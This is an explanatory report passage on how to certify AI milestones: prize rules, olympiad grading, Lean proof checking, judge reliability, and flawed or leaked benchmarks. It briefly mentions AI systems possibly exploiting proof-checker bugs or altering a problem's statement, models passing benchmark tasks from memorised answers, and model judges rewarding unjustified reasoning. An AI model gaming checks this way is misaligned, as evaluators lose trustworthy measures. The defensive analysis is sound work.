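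Guaranteed prize money attracts contestants even when the milestone looks out of reach, but winning it shows only that the winner beat the other contestants. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that the winner received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Under the March rules, the top entry would have won that prize with a score of 30%.

The interim awards went to the best ARC-AGI-3 entries published by the end of June and the end of September. To win one, a leading team had to share its methods while rivals could still use them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the first winner, The Duck, by Tufa Labs. It lets a small open model play by writing and running Python code, and it drops the oldest messages when the model's memory fills up. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) then used The Duck as the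 baseline for a rival system, Sarbloh, with the same model and graphics card. Tufa Labs still won the contest after sharing its method.

### The 2026 results

ARC Prize announced the results on December 4. Faisal reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25%, and that the winner was Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model. Tufa Labs came second on the puzzles and first on the games, but did not win the grand prize. ARC Prize paid out nearly $1 million in all, about $450,000 of it to Chen.

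In March, ARC Prize advertised a $200,000 bonus for "the first eligible solution" to reach 85%, but Faisal reports that the four teams above the mark shared $150,000. ARC Prize may have changed the rule during the contest or used its discretion, since its general rules allow it to issue more or fewer awards than planned. "First" would have been awkward to apply anyway, because a team can pass 85% on the private set without knowing it until the organisers release the scores. Sharing seems fairer than paying whoever uploaded first, but an equal share would be $37,500, and a team that entered for $200,000 would have some reason to complain.

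### New ideas or better engineering

ARC Prize hopes its contests will inspire new ideas, but the entry Frieder describes, which was among the top-ranked in both contests, owes much of its success to engineering. For each puzzle, several copies of a language model separately write programs to turn the example inputs into the example outputs, and test them on those examples. Another step inspects the solutions and revises the answers. In the games, each agent tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, which it can still read after its earlier messages are gone.

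The hard part was fitting the model into the four cards' 96 gigabytes of memory. Its 176 billion parameters take up 352 gigabytes at the common 16 bits each. The entry removes some parts of the model and stores others at three bits per parameter. At three bits, the full model would need only 66 gigabytes. The compressed model then gets further training to recover lost quality, and a smaller model drafts text ahead of it to speed it up. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the scores.

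Entrants in the first interim round also found that clever additions helped little. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs reported that hand-made tools hurt its model and that better base models helped. The third-placed entry included a generator of candidate moves and an arbiter to choose between them, but both were switched off in its best run.

More original methods appeared further down the rankings. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that uses no neural network and searches for the shortest rule explaining a puzzle. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the 2025 winner's system, it scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Faisal also mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% with less than 1/2,000 as many parameters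 as Frieder's.

The limits therefore seem to have led to both, but the prizes for top scores mainly rewarded engineering. ARC Prize runs a separate track for papers, which is probably the better way to pay for an idea that isn't yet competitive. It is unclear how much of the jump from 24% to 91% came from contestants' methods, because the open models they built on also improved during the year. Rerunning the 2025 winner's method with a 2026 model would give a rough estimate.

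### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO Prize) had to deal with closed models reaching its target before any publicly shared model did. The trading firm XTX Markets set up the prize in 2023 with a fund of $10 million. According to Oxford Mathematics, the original terms offered $5 million for the first publicly shared model capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school students, with the rest going to progress prizes. Renshaw (2023), in *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, an online discussion from the day the prize was announced, welcomed the condition that models be publicly shared.

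AIMO Prize wanted models to read the same problems as human contestants and write solutions that experts could grade by the usual olympiad standards. Its progress contests on Kaggle are simpler because a program checks only the final answers. In the first contest, it split $253,952 among the top five teams and reserved the rest of a $1.048 million pool for the first team to solve at least 47 of 50 problems on both the public and the private leaderboard. Requiring both makes a lucky win much less likely. A system that solves 90% of such problems has a 25% chance of reaching 47 on one set and a 6% chance of reaching it on both, with one attempt at each.

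Teams get many attempts at the public set. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an entry to the third contest, which allowed one graphics card and five hours for 50 problems. Over 21 runs, the same system scored between 34 and 42, with an average of 39.3. Nitarach estimates a 5.6% chance of scoring at least 42 on any one run. Over his 42 submissions, that would give a 91% chance of reaching a score of 42 at least once without any improvement to the system.

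His experiments also support the view that the base model matters most. Changing the instructions moved the score by about two points either way, while replacing the model with a smaller one from the same family lowered it by eight.

The best score in these contests rose from 29 in 2024 to 34 in 2025, and the top leaderboard score was 46 when Nitarach wrote in April 2026, one short of the target of 47. *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025), a forum post from the contest's early weeks, lists $270,000 for first place and $1,589,248 for reaching 47. *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), from the Japanese research institute NII, reports more than 4,000 teams and over $2.5 million in awards. A total that high suggests that somebody reached 47, unless it includes prizes that were offered but not awarded.

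Closed models had passed the milestone long before. Nitarach cites a March 2025 test that AIMO Prize ran with OpenAI, in which commercial models given enough computing power solved all 50 problems from the second contest. The best open entry had solved 34. Later that year, models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard on the olympiad itself. The companies couldn't claim the $5 million because they had not shared those models publicly.

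AIMO Prize thus measured closed models separately and kept the money for open ones. This avoided an argument over eligibility, because the condition had been in the terms from the start. It also means the prize can show only when an open model reached the milestone, not when AI first did. Open models have since come closer to the milestone. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra that entered the 2026 olympiad and wrote its proofs without tools or internet access. A gold medal would earn the $5 million only in a competition that AIMO Prize had approved for the purpose.

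In June, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest with a narrower definition of openness. It allows only models built on three families, OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus, whose developers publish their training data as well as the weights. Outsiders can therefore search that data for the test problems, which they can't do with most open models. The contest has six olympiad-style problems, and experts grade the proofs, as the founders originally intended.

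### What to publish before opening a contest

An administrator should publish the exact scoring program and pass mark, the hardware and time limits, the number of submissions each team may make, and which of a team's runs counts. The rules should carry a date and a list of later changes. Without that list, an outsider can't tell whether ARC Prize changed its 85% bonus in advance or after seeing the scores.

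The rules also need to specify what happens if several teams pass at once, nobody passes, or a winner turns out to be ineligible. Organisers should define every condition attached to the money. In March, ARC Prize made the $425,000 first prize depend on open-sourcing, an interview and "solution type", without explaining which types would qualify. Organisers need some discretion to deal with tricks they didn't foresee, but they should state who exercises it, who funds those people, how much evidence a disqualification requires and where a team can appeal.

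Finally, the rules should specify whether closed models may compete and who receives the prize if an AI system does most of the work. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's model Claude. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, the institute has not decided who should receive the prize, because its rules were written before anyone expected an AI to contribute.

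## Certifying by expert judges and proof checkers

When a milestone calls for a proof, an essay or a research report, a certifier needs a way to judge the work itself. Nobody could have written an answer key for the Riemann hypothesis, for example. The certifier can ask experts to judge the work or, if it is a mathematical proof, have a program check every step.

### Two gold medals in 2025

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students write proofs for six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Experts mark each answer from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42 (Marcus, *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*). In 2025, 72 of the 630 contestants won gold, which required at least 35 points.

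That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. The choice of markers mattered because five perfect answers are worth exactly 35, and losing a single point would have lowered either result from gold to silver.

OpenAI hired three former International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) medallists to grade each proof independently and finalised the scores once all three agreed, according to the announcement that Willison quotes. Google DeepMind had its answers graded by the IMO coordinators who mark the students' work. Google's Thang Luong, quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other*, argued that an evaluation without the IMO's marking guideline "could not make any claim about gold-medal level".

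Luong's argument is reasonable, because the guideline determines how many points markers deduct for a gap in a proof. Markers especially need one for messy proofs. A reader commenting on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* notes that a clean, expected proof is quick to grade, while coordinators must agree on how serious each gap in a messy one is. A panel hired by the developer also has a reason to be lenient, but OpenAI published its proofs, so other mathematicians could look for mistakes.

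The companies also disagreed about when they could announce their results. OpenAI announced its results on Saturday, July 19. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that Harmonic, another AI company, said the IMO board had asked it and the other participating companies to wait until July 28. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that a board member had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had. Both accounts may be true, because OpenAI had declined to take part in a formal contest and may never have heard about the later date. Google moved its announcement up to Monday.

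Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said that the IMO had "officially graded and certified" its result. But the organisers stressed that the AI results were unofficial and that they did not endorse the contest as a benchmark, according to Particle.news' *Google and OpenAI Claim Unofficial Gold at Math Olympiad, Prompting Benchmarking Debate*. The coordinator's post also raises the concern that a company can keep quiet about a bad result, whereas the IMO publishes a student's mark even if it is zero.

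Coordinators also see only the finished proof, so they can't tell how much computing it took or whether the company generated a thousand proofs and submitted the best. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in The Sizzle, warned against simple comparisons between models, or between models and students, when each team chooses its own test method. Google's certificate was stronger evidence than OpenAI's that the proofs deserved 35 points, but no outsider supervised either company's test conditions.

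In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported the first perfect IMO scores by AI. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* quotes Xiaohongshu as saying that no language model had previously achieved this under the IMO's "official judging process". The wording implies that the IMO again graded some companies' answers. A perfect score settles whether the AI earned the medal, but it doesn't help answer Tao's question about test conditions.

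### How a proof checker works

A proof checker removes the marker's discretion. The best known is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. For example, someone could use Lean to certify that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. Someone writes the statement in Lean: for all whole numbers m and n, if m is even and n is even, then m + n is even. The word "even" already has a definition in Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics. A number is even if it equals r + r for some whole number r.
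2. A person or an AI writes the proof. If m = a + a and n = b + b, then m + n = (a + b) + (a + b).
3. Lean expands this into a much longer raw proof that spells out every inference, including each step in rearranging the four terms.
4. A small program called the kernel checks every inference against the rules of logic, the axioms and the theorems it has already accepted. If one inference fails, it rejects the proof.

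Only the proof checker's kernel has to be trustworthy. The proof's author can be careless, dishonest or a machine, and the number of earlier failed attempts doesn't matter.

A proof accepted by a proof checker certifies that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement expresses what people meant, that the result is new, or that it matters.

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains how to read claims about Lean proofs, using the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October as an example. About 45% of them came with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code contained a sign error, which is the kind of mistake a proof checker would have caught, and have since been withdrawn. But the post warns that AI-written Lean code needs several tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had systematically run them on OpenAI's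 papers.

### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which a website now collects. AI companies often test their systems on them. In late 2025, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, gave problem 124 to the company's system, Aristotle. Within hours, Aristotle found a proof and wrote it in Lean.

The problem starts with a few whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1 ÷ (d − 1) add up to 1 or more. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Listing all their powers in order gives

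1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, 64, …

with a 1 for each of the three numbers. The question is which whole numbers are sums of entries in this list, using each entry at most once. For example, 20 is 16 + 4.

A known result, Brown's criterion, answers it. If a list begins with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1, then every positive whole number is such a sum. To see that the criterion applies, let x be the next entry. For each d, let dᵐ be its first power that isn't yet on the list. The powers of d already there add up to

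(dᵐ − 1) ÷ (d − 1).

Since dᵐ is at least x, this is at least (x − 1) ÷ (d − 1). Adding these amounts for all d gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1 ÷ (d − 1) add up to at least 1. So x exceeds the sum of the earlier entries by at most 1, which solves the problem.

The proof is this short because the list contains 1s. In the harder version, from the original paper, the list leaves out the 1s and other low powers, and the question is whether all sufficiently large numbers are sums. The list for 3, 4 and 7 might then begin 3, 4, 7, so Brown's criterion would fail at the first entry. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao as saying that Erdős "omitted a key hypothesis", which made the problem a consequence of Brown's result. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle solved the problem.

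Alexeev's Lean version was, as he had said, "a faithful formalization" of a slightly stronger form of the conjecture on the website. The mistake came earlier, when Erdős wrote something other than what he meant. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* reports that, for problem 367, Alexeev wrote the final formal statement by hand to guard against exploits by the AI. Writing the statement by hand is a good precaution against a system that changes the question, but it can't help when the published question is wrong.

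Problem 728 was a stronger result. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem that mathematicians regard as fully solved by AI on its own. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced the Lean proof, and Sothanaphan translated it into ordinary mathematics so that more people could read it.

The wording of a much more famous problem caused a similar dispute in September 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute also offers $1 million for settling whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. OpenAI published a Lean-checked proof that they can. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the proof establishes statements C and D of the official problem, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. Scientific American considers the problem solved as written, but notes that many experts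 imagine the problem without the force, which the proof's method needs. More proof checking can't settle that disagreement.

### Four checks on the Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib maintainers certified it in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using four criteria from the Xena Project post.

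1. **The statement is correct.** The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function called zeta, meaning the numbers at which it equals 0. The formal version requires every zero to have real part 1/2, except the negative even numbers, which the original hypothesis excludes too. It also leaves out the number 1, where zeta has no value but Lean has to assign one. This statement was already part of Mathlib, and specialists had examined it.
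2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same raw proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** An author could give a different statement the same name, so volunteers wrote a separate file with the official version. Two tools confirmed that it matches the theorem in the proof.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several independently written checkers accepted it. They worked on an exported copy that can't run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

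Someone can also cheat a proof checker by adding axioms. For example, anyone who adds "the Riemann hypothesis is true" as an axiom can prove it in one line. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Alpöge's release also proves related results about a larger family of functions, and uses its own statements for them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines these statements clause by clause. In two of them, a "greater than" sign excludes zeros that lie off the predicted line, and "greater than or equal to" would have made the statements false. A certifier should worry more about a statement that is weaker than people think, because a checker will accept a proof of it but will never accept a proof of a false statement.

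The certifiers used several checkers because one may have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models found a series of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026. Some people feared that an AI would exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof, although Breitner hasn't seen one try without being asked. In response, he created con-leche, a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it accepts only valid proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) adds that the software that turns con-leche into a working program could still introduce an error, so Lean also includes a version in another programming language, which is unlikely to have the same error.

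Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its reliability, so the same family of models produced both the Riemann proof and one of its checkers. Sutherland also used Claude to run his checks. This overlap would be a serious weakness if the certificate depended on con-leche alone, but the official kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the Riemann proof.

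The checks need about 100 gigabytes of memory but little time. Con-leche took just over three minutes on a large computer, and nanoda took 28 minutes. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, puts the proof at 250,000 pages. Reading it at a page a minute, 40 hours a week, would take two years.

An administrator should also compare the announcement with the formal statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the Xena Project's tests to the 26 Lean files behind its own website. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

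### How the Clay prize certifies a proof

The Clay Mathematics Institute relies on mathematicians' judgment, and its procedure takes years. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets out the steps, which the institute's board approved in 2018.

1. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute publishes a complete solution. Nobody can submit one directly to the institute.
2. Mathematicians examine the solution for at least two years.
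3. The institute decides whether they generally accept it. It may consider the articles, conferences and awards that the solution has led to.
4. If the institute thinks the solution deserves closer study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the field.
5. The institute decides whether to award the prize, and to whom.

The procedure makes a false pass very unlikely, but the institute is hard to hold to account. It gives solvers no explanation, normally keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years, and can change the rules at any time.

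The Riemann proof hasn't completed the first step. Alpöge posted it as code on his own website, as TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports, and a personal website has no referees. If a suitable journal published a proof in mid-2027, the institute could award the prize in mid-2029 at the earliest. The rules let the institute relax the publication requirements if experts advise that a solution is probably correct, but they contain no such exception for the two-year wait.

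On December 4, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance", but the institute did not award the prize. It acknowledged that formal verification was far less developed when it wrote the rules. It still considers slow evaluation valuable and is waiting for "rigorous human understanding" of the proof.

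That seems to go further than the 2018 rules, which require general acceptance and don't mention understanding. Acceptance used to come with understanding, since mathematicians rarely accepted a proof that nobody understood. Now they can accept one because proof checkers have verified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities already have "full confidence" in the Riemann proof, though work on explaining its ideas has only begun. The institute has good reasons to want understanding, which is much of what mathematicians value in a proof. But it should tell solvers whether the prize requires understanding and how it would judge whether a proof has been understood.

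The institute is also still discussing who should receive the money, Forshaw reports. The rules allow payment to "any person" without certain ties to the institute, which seems to rule out Claude. It's less clear whether Anthropic could qualify. US law often treats companies as persons, but the rules let a prize be divided among solvers "or their heirs", which suggests human winners. Alpöge is the obvious candidate, but the institute would still have to decide whether directing an AI counts as solving the problem. If it can't settle whose work the solution is, it may award nothing.

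The rules deal better with earlier human work. The institute can name the author of an insight on which a solution depends, or give that person a share of the prize. This could matter for Navier–Stokes. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster insists the key ideas came from Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. OpenAI has said it won't claim the Navier–Stokes prize, but the institute still has to decide whether the problem is solved.

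### How reliable judges are

Nobody can formally define what makes a research report good, so most open-ended work needs judges. The judges often compare two pieces of work blind, as in the proposed rule for month-long research projects.

Administrators can measure judges' reliability by giving the same work to two of them. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), by Dekoninck and colleagues, contains expert verdicts on more than 5,000 proofs written by language models. When two people judged the same proof, they agreed about 90% of the time. The best model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human verdict about 85% of the time. Many milestones depend on differences smaller than these disagreement rates of about 10% and 15%.

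Raw agreement can also look better than it is. Suppose 90% of the proofs in a test are wrong, and two lazy judges each reject 90% of them at random without reading any. They agree 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the time. A common correction is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

With an observed agreement of 90%, this gives 0.80 if chance alone would produce 50%, but only 0.44 if chance would produce 82%.

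Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. Two judges who agree on 90% of yes-or-no verdicts, with independent errors, are each right about 95% of the time. A majority of three such judges is right about 99% of the time. If all three had to approve a proof independently, they would almost never pass a bad one, but they would reject about 15% of good ones. OpenAI's olympiad panel had to reach a consensus, which avoids many of those rejections but lets one confident member persuade the others. In practice, judges' errors are not independent, since they may all miss a well-hidden gap.

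Model judges have some biases that are easy to measure. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of similar answers and then swapped their order. It gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. They also padded some answers by repeating points in different words. Two of the three models they tested usually preferred the padded version, and GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time. Later models may do better, and an administrator can check by repeating both tests in an afternoon. The usual remedy for the order effect is to run every comparison both ways and count a split verdict as a tie.

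Persuasive style is harder to correct for. Language models can write a wrong proof as confidently as a right one. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues had experts grade models' answers to that year's US math olympiad, then had two models grade them. The models gave points for unjustified reasoning and inflated scores by up to 20 times. Persuasive style can fool people too, as the first Loebner contest showed. LMArena now offers a ranking that adjusts statistically for length and formatting, but such adjustments can't detect a missing step in a fluent argument.

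Before relying on a judge, an administrator should test it on work of known quality, including wrong answers that are well written and right ones that are badly written. If the judge is a model, the administrator should also check whether it favours answers from its own developer's models. Model judges are cheap enough to screen every entry, and people can decide the close cases and any that affect a prize.

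### Choosing a checker, a panel or both

A proof checker alone is enough when experts have already agreed on a formal statement and only need to know whether it has been proved. The administrator should publish that statement before the contest opens, along with the permitted axioms and the checkers an entry must pass. Requiring a formal proof used to be hard to justify because writing one could take experts months or years. OpenAI needed only 17 more hours to formalise and check its Navier–Stokes proof with GPT-6 Astra, so the time required is no longer a strong objection for many problems.

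A panel of expert judges is a better choice than a proof checker when the quality of the explanation is part of the milestone, or when the work isn't mathematics. A panel also suits the International Mathematical Olympiad, because it gives partial credit for incomplete proofs and a checker can only accept or reject. To certify an AI system's result there, the organisers would need to supervise the run, mark the answers and publish every entrant's score.

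A milestone such as "an AI has solved an important open problem" needs both expert judges and proof checkers. Before anyone attempts the problem, a panel of experts should compare the formal statement with the original papers and look for an easy proof. Spending an afternoon applying Brown's criterion would have exposed the flaw in problem 124. After a system submits a proof, the proof checkers verify it. The panel then searches for earlier solutions, decides how much of the work the system did, and compares the wording of the certificate with what the system proved.

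## Correcting, replacing and retiring a benchmark

Nobody noticed the mistake in Erdős problem 124 until an AI system solved the problem. Benchmarks contain similar mistakes, which administrators often discover only when systems become good enough to expose them. Administrators may also have to revise a benchmark because its questions have leaked or because it is saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between systems.

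How to fix a benchmark depends on what went wrong, since a harder test won't help if the answer key was faulty. The scores can help identify the cause.

| Cause | Pattern in the scores | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Scores level off below 100%, and strong systems fail the same tasks, often with the same answer | Have experts redo those tasks | Correct or remove the tasks, then rescore |
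| Leakage | Systems do better on old tasks than on equally hard new ones, or pass tasks that are almost impossible to pass honestly | Write new tasks, and test whether systems can recite the old ones | Replace the tasks |
| Saturation | Several systems score near the maximum, with gaps smaller than the error margin | Run the same systems on a harder test | Retire the test or add harder tasks |

These patterns can hide one another. Suppose a share e of the tasks is so faulty that correct solutions fail. If a system solves a share s of the sound tasks and has memorised accepted answers to a share r of the faulty ones, its score is

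s × (1 − e) + r × e.

The score alone doesn't reveal s, which is what a certifier wants to know.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a corrected version of SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023. Many of the original's bug reports were vague or came with tests that rejected good fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers independently reviewing each one, and kept 500.

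By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw the engineers reported.

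They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and required details that weren't in the bug report. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix fails if it gives the function another name. In another 26, the tests were too broad. One bug report describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests also check the repair of two other faults. The remaining seven had other flaws.

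The audit covered only problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems it found make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A system that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would have scored at most 83.6%, and the record was less than three points below that.

Some systems could also pass flawed problems from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the bug report doesn't specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that this parameter was added around version 4.1, which it could only have known from its training data.

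With e at 16.4%, a score of 80.9% could come from a system that is close to saturating the test, solving 97% of the sound problems with no memorised answers. It could also come from a system that solves only 90% of the sound problems but has memorised accepted answers to a third of the flawed ones.

To look for leaks more broadly, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the official fix and might have revealed parts of it, so another model checked the strongest cases for such hints. All three models could recite details of some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced an exact code change when given little more than the problem's ID. This is convincing evidence of leakage, but it doesn't show how much the leaks raised any model's score.

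OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its probes found fewer and milder leaks and no model recited a complete fix. OpenAI had some interest in the decision because an Anthropic model held the record, but one of the models it exposed was its own. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and runs 484 of its 500 problems. SWE-bench Pro is probably a temporary replacement, because its problems also come from public code and BenchJack found exploitable flaws in its grader.

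### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

SWE-bench Verified still contained errors after three reviewers had checked each problem. Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025 by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, had a further difficulty because its makers selected questions that AI systems got wrong. Experts around the world competed for $500,000 in prizes by submitting very hard questions in their own fields. The makers first tested each question on several leading models and sent only those the models failed to human reviewers.

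Filtering out questions that models answer correctly removes easy questions but keeps those with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer, and the models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 of the 950 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. If the models could answer 95% of the sound questions, about half of the remaining questions would be faulty. Better models make the problem worse, and human reviewers have to catch errors in questions that few people can answer.

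FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, used its own AI research agent to compare the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam with published papers, and had human experts assess a sample of the results. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025) estimates that published evidence directly contradicts 29% of the answers. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each of which decayed almost at once, and calculations suggest it would be a solid. FutureHouse also noted that the exam's reviewers didn't have to verify a question writer's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

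The exam's makers then had experts recheck the biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that the experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of them. The two figures measure slightly different things, but both are far too high for a test on which companies advertise gains of a few points. The makers had already cut the exam from 3,000 questions to 2,500 after asking the public to report errors, and they later started a second version that they keep updating.

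*HLE-Verified* (2026) used experts and models to check all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It accepted 641 as they were, revised 1,170 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many revisions were small, so these counts don't mean that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original problem or answer was faulty, so these errors had made the exam look harder than it was.

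Strong models can also help find the errors. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. They first marked several of its correct answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. Each correction raised the model's score by two percentage points, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

This kind of audit can introduce its own bias. If experts recheck only the answers marked wrong, the model's score can rise but never fall, and they will miss any question on which the key and the model share a mistake. They should also recheck a random sample of the answers marked correct, preferably without knowing which answer came from the key.

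### FrontierMath

FrontierMath also had more errors than its makers expected. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark in 2024, it estimated from a sample that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags, and a month later Epoch released version 2, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

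| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking broadly similar. The old scores were therefore mostly reliable for choosing the best model, but they badly understated how much mathematics the models could do.

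FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how much errors in a benchmark can lower a score. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems, or 31%, on version 1. GPT-5.4 Pro later set a new record by solving 18, or 38%. Epoch's audit found errors in 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. Two of the 50 were public, so only 29 to 31 of the private problems were sound. If GPT-5.4 Pro earned all its credit on those, it solved about 60% of the problems it could reasonably have been expected to solve. This is a rough estimate, because a model can sometimes get credit on a problem with a minor error.

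In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised tier, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That is roughly 60 points above GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38% about half a year earlier, but more than a third of the rise may come from the corrections.

Version 2 has 41 private Tier 4 problems, so 97.6% means 40 correct answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 87% to almost 100%. A better model could solve only one more problem, too small a difference to mean anything. The audit also makes saturation a more credible explanation of the score, since an answer key full of errors would have kept Astra well below the maximum.

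Epoch's newer benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), has no answer key that could be wrong. It collects 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website on these problems, chose them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five systems tested, solved two problems (3%).

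Lean removes the risk of accepting a wrong proof, but a problem's formal statement can still differ from what Erdős meant. Once someone publishes a solution, later systems can learn it from their training data, so that problem no longer tests whether a system can solve an open problem. The administrators will have to retire problems one at a time, so scores from different years will cover different sets of problems.

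### METR's time horizon

A percentage score loses its meaning when the tasks change, so some researchers have looked for units that could still be used with new tasks. METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is expressed in human working time. The disputed results for GPT-5.6 Sol are time horizons. The usual version is the 50% horizon, the length of task that a system has a 50% chance of completing.

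METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Each AI system then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula for the probability p that a system completes a task of length t:

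log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

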